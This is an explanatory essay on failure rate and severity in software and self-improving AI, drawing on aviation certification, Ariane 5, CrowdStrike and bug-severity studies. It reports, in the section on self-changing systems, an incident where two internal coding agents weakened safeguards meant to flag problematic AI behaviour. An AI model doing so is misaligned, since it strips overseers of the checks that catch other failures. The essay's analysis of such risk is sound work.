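# How Often and How Badly Self-Improving AI Systems Fail, and Why Severity Is Hard to Predict for Arbitrary Code

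## Failure rate and failure severity

A program's failure rate is how often it goes wrong, and its failure severity is how much harm results when it does. In a lot of everyday software, all failures do about the same amount of harm, so the failure rate is enough to tell which of two programs will do less. Severity has to be considered separately when one failure can do a thousand or a million times as much harm as another. This is increasingly true of AI systems that write and run code, some of which now help write the code of their successors.

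Suppose two systems do the same job. System A fails once in every 100 tasks, and each failure costs $1,000. System B fails once in every 10,000 tasks, and each failure costs $1 million. On average, A loses $1,000 × 1/100 = $10 per task, and B loses $1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $100. B fails a hundredth as often as A but loses ten times as much per task.

B will also look like the better system for a long time. Over 1,000 tasks, A fails about ten times and causes about $10,000 of damage. B has roughly a 90% chance of completing the same tasks without a failure (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905). Most owners who ran both systems for that long would correctly measure about $10,000 of damage from A and none from B, and would buy B.

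### Faults, failures and reach

Engineers had most of the vocabulary for this in place before modern AI. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, traced how a system goes wrong, from a fault through an error to a failure. A *fault* is a defect in a program, and it can lie dormant for years until some input sets it off. Once active, it produces an *error*, a wrong value somewhere in the system's internal state. A *failure* happens when the error gets out and the program visibly does the wrong thing. Plenty of errors never get out, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it. (The 2004 definition of a fault is wider than this, and takes in cosmic rays and intruders as well as bad code.)

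The *failure rate* is the number of failures per run, per hour or per task. A program full of faults can have a very low failure rate if nothing triggers them. The unit also matters, because the number of failures per day depends on how many tasks the program is given. A program that fails once in 10,000 tasks fails on average once a year for a customer who gives it 10,000 tasks a year, and a hundred times a day for a company that gives it a million tasks a day.

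Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a system has failed by its purpose, which may differ from what its written specification requires. A program can follow its specification and still fail because the specification left something out. Sometimes people recognise that kind of failure only from the damage it causes.

*Severity* is how much harm a failure does once it occurs. Depending on the application, this might be measured by the length of an outage, the danger to human life, the kind of information that leaks, or the extent of data corruption and the chance of recovering from it. Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of the scale by comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service. The harm is similar to the benefit in a minor failure and orders of magnitude, "or even incommensurably," greater in a catastrophic one. If a successful task is worth $150, one of B's failures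 costs more than 6,000 times the benefit, which is well towards the catastrophic end, while one of A's costs about seven times the benefit.

The same taxonomy distinguishes reliability, which is continuity of correct service, from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A level crossing whose barriers drop every time its electronics lose power is unreliable but safe. Engineers call a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Dependability covers both attributes, since a dependable system avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable".

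*Expected loss* puts rate and severity into one number. For each possible failure, multiply its probability by its severity, then add up the results:

expected loss = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

A and B each had only one kind of failure, so each sum had a single term. Real programs have many, and the severities in the sum depend on something outside the code, the program's *reach*. Reach is everything a program can affect through its permissions, its connections, the number of copies running and its own skill. For example, a clean-up script with a mistyped folder name deletes the wrong files. On a laptop, it destroys one person's work. The same mistake destroys everybody's work if the script has an administrator's permissions on a shared server, and destroys the backups too if it can connect to the backup system. Skill is part of reach because a program that can find and exploit weaknesses in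 other software may affect machines that nobody meant to connect it to.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the AI company uses its Claude models in its own work. In one incident it reports, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce AI models. Claude took about two hours to isolate the trigger, a single obscure debugging flag. The flag would have been a nuisance on one machine, but it became an emergency because so many jobs were running with it.

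Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work thought it would have taken a person four years. But the drop in the number of errors does not show how severe the worst remaining error could be.

### Where the average misleads

Expected loss is the right figure for someone who runs very many tasks and can pay for every failure. An insurer covering a million of B's tasks a day would pay out on about a hundred failures, or $100 million, and could cover those payouts by charging a little over $100 a task. Expected loss is less useful when the payer cannot survive a failure, or when a few events make up nearly all of the total.

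The first issue is survival. A small firm earns $150 on each of B's tasks, pays the money out to its owners as it arrives, and keeps $500,000 in reserve. One failure would bankrupt it, even though its earnings exceed its expected loss by $50 a task. Its chance of getting through 10,000 tasks without a failure is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. The positive average is misleading because a bankrupt firm has no later earnings to make up for the loss. Later earnings also can't make up for other irreversible losses, such as a death or the destruction of the only copy of some data.

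Suppose a large system fails 1,000 times a year. In 999 of those failures the damage is $100, and in one it is $10 million. The average failure costs about $10,100, though no single failure costs close to that. An engineering team that eliminated every small failure would cut the failure rate by 99.9% but the annual loss by only about 1%. The estimate of annual loss is also shaky, because nearly all of it depends on the probability of the large failure, the kind the team has seen least often. If such failures actually happen once every four months, the expected loss roughly triples.

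Partly for such reasons, engineers often do not reduce failures to a single sum. Avižienis and colleagues write that designers rank a system's possible failures by severity and generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. A buyer might accept $1,000 failures once in 50 tasks and $1 million failures once in a million. A would then pass, but B would exceed its limit by a factor of a hundred, however good its overall record. This approach also works for harms that are hard to price, since limiting how often people may die does not require putting a dollar value on a death.

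People have to choose these limits, and they may choose ones stricter than the job needs. Avižienis and colleagues cite the AAS, a system meant to replace the ageing air traffic control computers in the United States. Its original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to five minutes. The project failed anyway, for several reasons, and wasted $1.5 billion. A limit can also be too strict to check. Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to around one in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for any feasible amount of testing to confirm. The method also depends on designers knowing a failure's severity level before it happens.

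### Systems that change themselves

That assumption is hardest to defend for a *self-improving system*, one that changes its own code, weights, prompts or tools, or builds its successor, to perform better. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and prompts are the written instructions it receives. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts such software by how deep the changes go. At the shallow end, some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to look different to a scanner, without improving it. Other programs tune themselves against a fixed measure of success and soon stop improving. In Yampolskiy's example, an optimising program applied to its own source code might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, then stop improving after a few more.

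Yampolskiy's deepest category was recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at making improvements. In 2015 he called it purely theoretical. He considered whether teams of human scientists and software tools were an indirect version, but decided they did not really qualify because the scientists stayed the same from one generation of software to the next. AI companies now give research work to agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out long tasks by themselves. His objection is weaker for these agents because they improve when the underlying model improves.

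OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the gain could come from better delegation. Anthropic uses a different measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Neither company has described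 a system that designs and builds its successor with no human direction. Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about that stage in an account with data up to May 2026.

All of these figures are rates, so they don't measure how severe the failures are. OpenAI's estimates also differ sharply by type of work, with 79% success at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher who gets back serving code that does not run has lost an afternoon, but a monitoring agent that misses a problem may let an expensive training run go to waste. The 21% of monitoring tasks that are unsuccessful could therefore do more harm in total than the 75% of coding tasks that are. A rare failure can also make other failures worse. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards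 meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Two agents would barely change a failure rate, but these safeguards exist to catch other failures before they do much harm, so weakening them can make unrelated failures more severe.

Self-improvement also makes past measurements out of date. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification to a system in use as development, which is where programmers introduce new faults. A conventional program is modified at each update, but a self-improving system may change constantly, so that its measured failure rate describes a version no longer in use. Proofs of safety have the same weakness. Yampolskiy points out that a proof applies only to specific source code and somebody has to redo it when the code changes, although he suspects that re-proving a slightly altered program is easier than starting again. He also worries about faults too mild to hurt performance.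 Nobody notices them, each generation inherits them, and they may build on one another until the system breaks down or starts to misjudge the quality of its successors, which would mean that the faults had reached the process meant to correct them.

Greater reach is probably a large part of why failures become more severe as systems become more capable. Owners tend to give more permissions to a system that seldom fails, and a more skilful system can do more with each permission. A system that fails less often can therefore still pose more risk. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be both the best aligned it had built and the one that posed the most risk.

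One way to bound severity before a program runs is to limit its reach from outside. A program with no permissions and no connections can do little damage, but it can also do little work. To allow a program more reach and still bound the harm, someone has to determine from the code itself what it could do. This is much harder for *arbitrary code*, meaning any program that can be written in a general-purpose language, with no restriction on its form and no prior vetting. A system that rewrites itself freely can produce arbitrary code with every revision, and someone must decide whether to run each new version before it has any record of failures.

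## Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule

Aircraft makers also have to show that a system is safe before it has any record of failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a maximum failure rate for each level of severity, and both number the requirement 25.1309 in their rules. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way for makers of large aeroplanes to meet it, using severity classes and rates that match EASA's.

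### Severity classes and their limits

The limits apply to *failure conditions*, which are effects on the aircraft or the people in and around it, whichever parts caused them. For example, losing all engine power is the same failure condition whether a fuel pump or a computer causes it.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
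| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A dangerously overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

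The tolerated rate falls by a factor of 100 with each severity class above minor. At these limits, a catastrophic failure condition adds no more to the expected loss than a hazardous one if it does at most 100 times as much harm.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that design faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking this by adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

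The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the total risk depends on how many there are. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer one of them about once in a million hours. The British regulators thought severe accidents from all causes happened about that often. Regulators still rely on the old assumption. The International Federation of Airworthiness uses the same arithmetic to explain the rate that EASA plans to apply to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

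Besides a low enough rate, the rule requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so designers have to assume that any one part could break on any flight. The FAA also rejects a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure condition can happen.

### From a function to its parts

Engineers begin a hazard analysis early in the design, starting with what the aircraft needs to do. Thrust reversers, for example, direct an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If they fail to open on the runway, the aircraft needs more distance to stop, and the engineers might class that as major. If one opens in flight, the pilots could lose control, which would be catastrophic. So before anybody chooses a valve or writes any code, the engineers can set a limit of one in a billion on the chance of a reverser opening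 in flight.

They then examine the individual parts. Suppose, in a much simplified design, that a reverser can open in flight only if a control valve fails after a mechanical lock has broken. The broken lock is a *latent* failure, meaning that nothing alerts the crew to it, so it can last for many flights until a mechanic inspects the lock.

The FAA gives a numerical example with unnamed parts, which can be treated as the valve and the lock. The valve fails once in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is 1 in 4 million. The lock fails four times in a million hours and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, so its chance of being broken by the end of that interval is about 1 in 250. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in a billion per flight, or 1 in 2.5 billion per hour.

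This meets the limit, but the combination is still non-compliant in the FAA's example. A separate rule limits the probability of the latent failure to 1 in 1,000, because once the lock is broken, a single valve failure would be catastrophic. Inspecting the lock every 250 hours would bring the probability within that limit.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the valve and the lock fail independently. If a leak from one hydraulic pipe could disable both, the FAA would count that as a single failure and find the design unacceptable, however unlikely the leak was. Engineers therefore spend much of the analysis looking for shared causes, such as a common power supply or a mistake in the specification.

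The calculation also needs a failure rate for every part. Engineers can often get the rate for a valve or a lock from service records. New software that controls the valve has no such records, so the obvious way to get its failure rate is to test the software.

### What testing can confirm

Suppose a program runs n times without failing. If its true probability of failure is p per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%, since a higher p would make the clean record even less likely:

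(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*.

Each failure of System B in the previous section cost $1 million. A buyer who saw it complete 1,000 tasks without a failure could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that it failed less than about once in 333 tasks. Its expected loss could therefore be as high as $3,000 a task, compared with $10 for System A.

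The rule works the same way for hours of operation. To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit and 340 years for a thousand units. If the software failed once during testing, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot verify software failure rates this low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testing ten copies at once would take an average of about 114,000 years to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies, it would still take about 114 years.

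Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, a program that has run for n hours without failing has an n/(n + m) chance of running for another m hours without failing. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another year. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use this result to estimate that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion would take around 115,000 years of testing. This is about a third of the figure from the rule of three because it corresponds to a lower level of confidence.

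An alternative is to keep finding and fixing faults, and estimate the final failure rate from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first few fixes. But each remaining fault took longer to find. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

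Data from IBM shows how rarely some of the remaining faults cause failures. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) studied faults in nine of the company's products and estimated how often each would cause a failure. About a third would do so on average once in 5,000 years of use, and only about 2% would do so more than once in 50 years. Few datasets allow this calculation, because most record the faults but not how much people used the software. Adams had both because IBM charged customers by machine usage, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*

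A program with a thousand faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years would fail about once every five years on one machine, and more than five times a day across 10,000 machines. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a small number of frequent faults early on. He also warned that fixes introduce new faults, so a typical user was better off not fixing most of the faults discovered later until they caused trouble. This advice is sensible when the aim is to have fewer problems, but it could be disastrous if one of the 5,000-year faults can bring down an aircraft.

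Engineers could also have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers given the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and saw far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Engineers could measure the rate of shared failures directly, but confirming a limit of one in a billion would take as long as the test they were trying to avoid.

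Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day in service, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, a comparable test takes only about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. An AI service that handles a million tasks a day could complete three billion trials in about eight years. The company would have to leave the model unchanged throughout, and a catastrophic failure during the trial would harm real people.

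### Software levels without failure rates

Aviation deals with this by not giving software a failure rate at all. DO-178C, the main industry standard for airborne software, instead ties the amount of care in development to the severity of what the software could cause. It has five levels:

- Level A, for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, has 71 objectives for the developers to meet.
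- Level B, for hazardous conditions, has 69.
- Level C, for major conditions, has 62.
- Level D, for minor conditions, has 26.
- Level E, for software with no safety effect, has none.

The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a requirement and reviewing the design. Testing also becomes stricter with severity. At Level C, the tests have to execute every statement. At Level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software opens a valve only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the developers must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the valve opens.

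A Level A program has no assigned failure probability, and DO-178C does not let engineers use the level in place of one. In the reverser example, engineers could enter one failure in 10 million hours for the valve, but they could not enter one failure in a billion hours for its software just because the developers had met all 71 objectives.

The approach depends on knowing what a component does and what it is connected to. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous near the ground. Its software might be complex, but its possible failures are easy to summarise. It can give a false alert, show misleading information or lose the ability to predict windshear. Engineers can work out how bad each failure would be without understanding every line of code.

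Even an entertainment system's connections matter, because it belongs in the lowest class only if its maker can show that a malfunction in it will not affect anything the aircraft needs. The same code could need a higher level if it were used elsewhere. The Ariane 5 rocket, covered in the next section, shows how much damage can result when engineers move a component without checking it again. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA expects it to at least assess the effect on the existing safety analysis.

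Engineers have none of this knowledge about arbitrary code. They cannot draw up a short list of ways it could go wrong, because it has no stated function. They also don't know what it will connect to, so they cannot say how far each failure could spread and have no basis for choosing a level. A program that rewrites itself might also gain a new function after the assessment.

The problem is milder for AI models, because people usually know what job they have given a model, though not how it does the job. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a model's inner workings are too opaque to provide the understanding that aviation relies on. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check or limit its actions.

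### Process as evidence

Many researchers doubt that careful development is good evidence of how often software will fail. A team can meet every objective and still leave a serious fault, and nobody has measured how much each objective lowers the failure rate at the levels aviation needs. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can compare development methods only for programs that fail often enough to observe. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore worries that when engineers could measure a program's reliability but follow a standard that doesn't require it, they may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

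Airliners have an excellent safety record, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this can be consistent with the limits of testing. The even odds in Littlewood and Strigini's result apply to someone who knows only that the program has a clean record. But if an engineer who has examined the design closely is 95% confident that the program has no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours.

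This makes the required testing feasible, because engineers don't have to test for a billion hours before the first flight. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start. The first year's flying then supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable because the estimate is low enough at every stage. Investigators also study failures, and regulators order repairs before the same fault can cause something worse.

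I find the safety record convincing for aircraft as a whole, but weaker as evidence for DO-178C.

Backup systems, trained pilots and accident investigations all contribute to aviation's safety record, and their effects can't be separated from those of the software standard using the record alone. The record also includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among failures caused by unanticipated interactions between components, some of which were working as their requirements specified. More careful coding does little to prevent such failures, because they happen when engineers misjudge what the software could do to the aircraft.

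The argument from prior confidence is also hard to apply to self-improving AI. It works only if there is good reason to believe, before testing, that the system is probably free of serious faults, and if future operation will resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby say that software updates can break the second condition, and a self-improving system may update itself constantly.

### Catastrophic risk in AI law

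Recent AI laws define catastrophic harm, but the two main American state laws and the EU's code of practice do not set a tolerated rate for it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. This severity threshold is far higher than aviation's, which is two deaths. But the law doesn't quantify "foreseeable and material", whereas the FAA defines "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their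 own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition instead, so it has the same gap.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to aviation's method. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The estimates can be numerical or qualitative, such as a position on a grid from low to high. Each company then decides whether the risk is acceptable using criteria it wrote itself. An aircraft maker also estimates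 its own failure rates, but must compare them with limits that the regulator chose.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, for AI, a failure rate of one in a million might call for modest assurance, and that risks to human existence might require one in a trillion. They call these figures speculative and say that the risks of AI applications need more analysis before anyone can place them on such a scale. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in a trillion per hour through testing alone would take three trillion failure-free hours.

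## Ariane 5 and nineteen Java projects: judging severity from code

Aircraft engineers assign a severity class to an effect on the aircraft, then work back to the software that could cause it. Starting with a piece of code and working out how much harm it could do is harder, because much of what determines the harm is outside the code. For example, investigators traced the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight to a single conversion between two number formats.

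### Flight 501

Ariane 5 first took off on 4 June 1996, carrying four satellites to study interactions between the Sun and the Earth, according to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996). It veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board explained why six weeks later in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference units, one active and one backup, which measured its orientation and movement. The active unit sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. Both units had the same hardware and software, and the software was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

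Part of that software aligned the unit before launch, by working out which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still. Its results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This feature had been added more than ten years earlier, for previous Ariane rockets, so that the team could restart quickly if a countdown stopped in the last few seconds. A fresh alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they could miss a short launch window. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it because its launch preparation was different, but the developers kept it so that the software would match that of the earlier rockets.

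The failure took a little over two seconds, counting from the first error to the break-up:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. By 36.7 seconds after ignition, an alignment value related to that velocity had grown too large for a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767.
2. The backup unit tried to convert the value to a 16-bit integer. This raised an error, and the unit's computer shut down.
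3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data about its own failure. The main computer treated this as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces tore the boosters loose, which set off the self-destruct system.

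The developers knew that conversions like this could fail, and had protected four of the seven variables they found to be at risk. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, and reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, this was true of the value that later caused the failure. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

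The error could still have been harmless, since nothing in flight depended on the alignment results. In the Board's view, it became fatal because of a rule that any error should shut down the unit's computer. The rule was sensible for random hardware faults, because a healthy backup could take over. But both units shared this design error, and the backup had failed first.

So the same lines of code could have had very different consequences. They did no harm on Ariane 4, because the value could not get near the limit, but they destroyed Ariane 5 and its satellites. They would probably have done no harm on Ariane 5 either if its units had kept sending their best estimates after an error, as the Board recommended. Someone reading only the conversion could have seen that it would fail if the number was too large. To work out how bad that would be, they would also have needed to know the rocket's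 trajectory, the shutdown rule, the design of the backup and how the main computer handled diagnostic data.

Moving the code to Ariane 5 mainly raised the probability of failure, from almost zero to near certainty. The failure was severe because of the shutdown rule and the identical backup. Engineers could not have predicted either the probability or the severity from the software's clean record on Ariane 4.

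### A missing field on millions of computers

CrowdStrike's July 2024 update to Falcon, security software that watches computers for signs of an attack, involved an equally small fault. *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024) describes a detection feature, released that February, whose definition listed 21 input fields although the software supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the last field, so the software never looked it up. The first few updates also used a wildcard there. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out an update that needed the twenty-first value. The software read past the end of its list, and the computer crashed.

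An error like this in an ordinary application usually closes only that application. Falcon ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error could crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike also sent the update everywhere at once, without first trying it on a small group of customers. The update crippled millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024), about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those machines and waited, the same fault would have crashed about 85,000.

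The update contained only configuration data. The faulty code had been on customers' machines for months, so a review of that day's code changes would have missed it. CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of fields and made the software check the length of its list. It now also releases such updates in stages, which will limit the damage from undiscovered faults.

### Finding bugs and grading them

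The Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike bugs are famous because they did so much damage, so they are not typical. In *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation Using Source Code Metrics*, Mashhadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of severity in 1,668 real bugs from 19 open-source Java projects. They studied methods, which are named blocks of code that usually do one job, and counted a method as buggy if the patch for a bug changed or removed it. They then compared the 3,358 buggy methods with about 77,000 other methods from the same parts of the programs.

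The severity labels came from the projects' issue trackers. The person who reports a bug usually picks its label, and developers may change it later. The projects came from two collections with different scales, so the researchers merged some levels, leaving two in Defects4J (high and low) and three in Bugs.jar (critical, major and minor).

They then calculated ten metrics for each method, such as its length, its readability and the number of independent paths through it. They compared two groups of methods using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a method picked at random from the first group scores higher than one picked at random from the second, minus the probability that it scores lower. They called an effect negligible below 0.147, small up to 0.33 and medium up to 0.474. With a negligible effect, someone using the metric to tell which of two methods came from which group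 would be right less than about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The table compares five of the metrics. There were four comparisons between severity levels, one in Defects4J and three in Bugs.jar.

| Metric | Buggy or not buggy | More or less severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | Medium effect | Negligible in all four comparisons |
| Maintainability index (combines length and complexity) | Medium effect | Negligible in all four |
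| Fan-out (dependence on other methods) | Medium effect | Small in one, negligible in three |
| Halstead effort (estimated from the symbols in the code) | Medium effect | Small in two, negligible in two |
| Halstead difficulty (also estimated from the symbols) | Small or medium effect | Small in three, negligible in one |

All ten metrics were useful for distinguishing buggy methods from the rest. But across the ten metrics and four severity comparisons, 32 of the 40 effects were negligible and the other eight were small. Long methods are more likely to contain a bug, but their length barely predicts how severe it is.

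To find out why, Mashhadi and colleagues examined 60 bugs that were either severe but in simple code or low-severity but in complex code. One low-severity bug was in a method of about 120 lines, full of nested conditions. Many of the severe bugs were in short methods that did something sensitive, such as checking whether a user had permission to open a file path. Seven of the ten security bugs in the sample were severe bugs in simple code.

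A critical bug can look minor in the code. In one mathematics library, a formula for a probability density contained −dim / 2, where dim is the number of dimensions. Java drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so for three dimensions it calculated −1 instead of −1.5. The fix was to write −0.5 × dim. The formula raises 2π to this power, so the faulty version gave the right density for an even number of dimensions and one about 2.5 times too high for an odd number. The harm depends on who uses the result. With the same library code, a student might lose a mark on an exercise, while an engineer might misjudge the risk of a part breaking.

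Mashhadi and colleagues also tried Infer and SpotBugs, two static analysis tools that search code for known patterns of mistakes without running it. The tools found only 2% to 7% of the buggy methods, and only 7% to 9% of the methods they flagged were buggy. Their accuracy was above 90%, but this means little because so few methods had bugs. In Defects4J, a tool that never flagged anything would have been about 96% accurate.

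Only SpotBugs gave usable severity ratings. Its F1 score for severity, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of real cases it found, was 1.7% on Defects4J and 0.1% on Bugs.jar. It didn't correctly grade any critical bugs. This is partly because it appears to give every instance of a pattern the same rating. In one project, it seems to have correctly spotted a text-encoding bug that the developers had labelled major, but it gave the bug the same low rating it gives that pattern everywhere.

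These scores may slightly understate how well the tools work. Many developers already use them, and may have fixed the bugs that the tools catch easily before anyone compiled the collections. The metrics are also crude, since none reflects what a method is for.

### Language models and bug reports

A bug report often describes what went wrong for the user, which is a more direct indication of severity than the length of a method. Researchers have tried to predict severity from these descriptions for well over a decade, and recently they have started using language models. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, tested two such models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 2,000 reports about Eclipse, a set of programming tools. The models labeled each report critical, major, minor or trivial. The test set had about the same number of each,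 so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

Without extra training, the models had F1 scores of 31% and 32%, averaged over the four levels. This was worse than older programs that mostly count words, which scored 43% to 49%. Both models called most reports minor and found fewer than one in six of the critical ones. (The researchers' software recorded an answer as minor if it contained no recognisable label, which may explain some of this.)

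After training on 16,000 labelled reports, Llama 3 scored 53%, the highest in the study, but this was not detectably better than the 52% scored by CodeBERT, a model about a sixtieth of its size. Llama 3 missed 64% of the critical reports. Qwen 2.5 missed 31% of them, but it also labelled almost half of the major reports critical and correctly identified only 21% of the minor ones.

Most of Llama 3's mistakes were off by one severity level, so a team could use it cautiously. If people checked every report that it rated major or higher, they would see 95% of the critical ones, but they would have to read 57% of all reports. Kanatov and colleagues estimate that this share would rise to about 74% with a more realistic mix of severities, and they conclude that none of the models should route reports without a person checking the result.

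The severity labels are unreliable. Two thirds of Eclipse reports have the default label, "normal", which many reporters never change, so the researchers left these out. They also cite a 2016 study by Tian and colleagues, which found inconsistent severities in about 51% of duplicate reports, where different people had described the same bug. If that rate holds for the reports in this test, a second human reporter would have matched the recorded label about half the time, which is close to Llama 3's accuracy of 53%.

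### How far experts agree

People who report bugs may be careless or in a hurry, but professional security teams rate software weaknesses with a detailed method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The evaluator answers eight questions, including how an attacker would get access and how much data the attack could expose. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher counts as critical.

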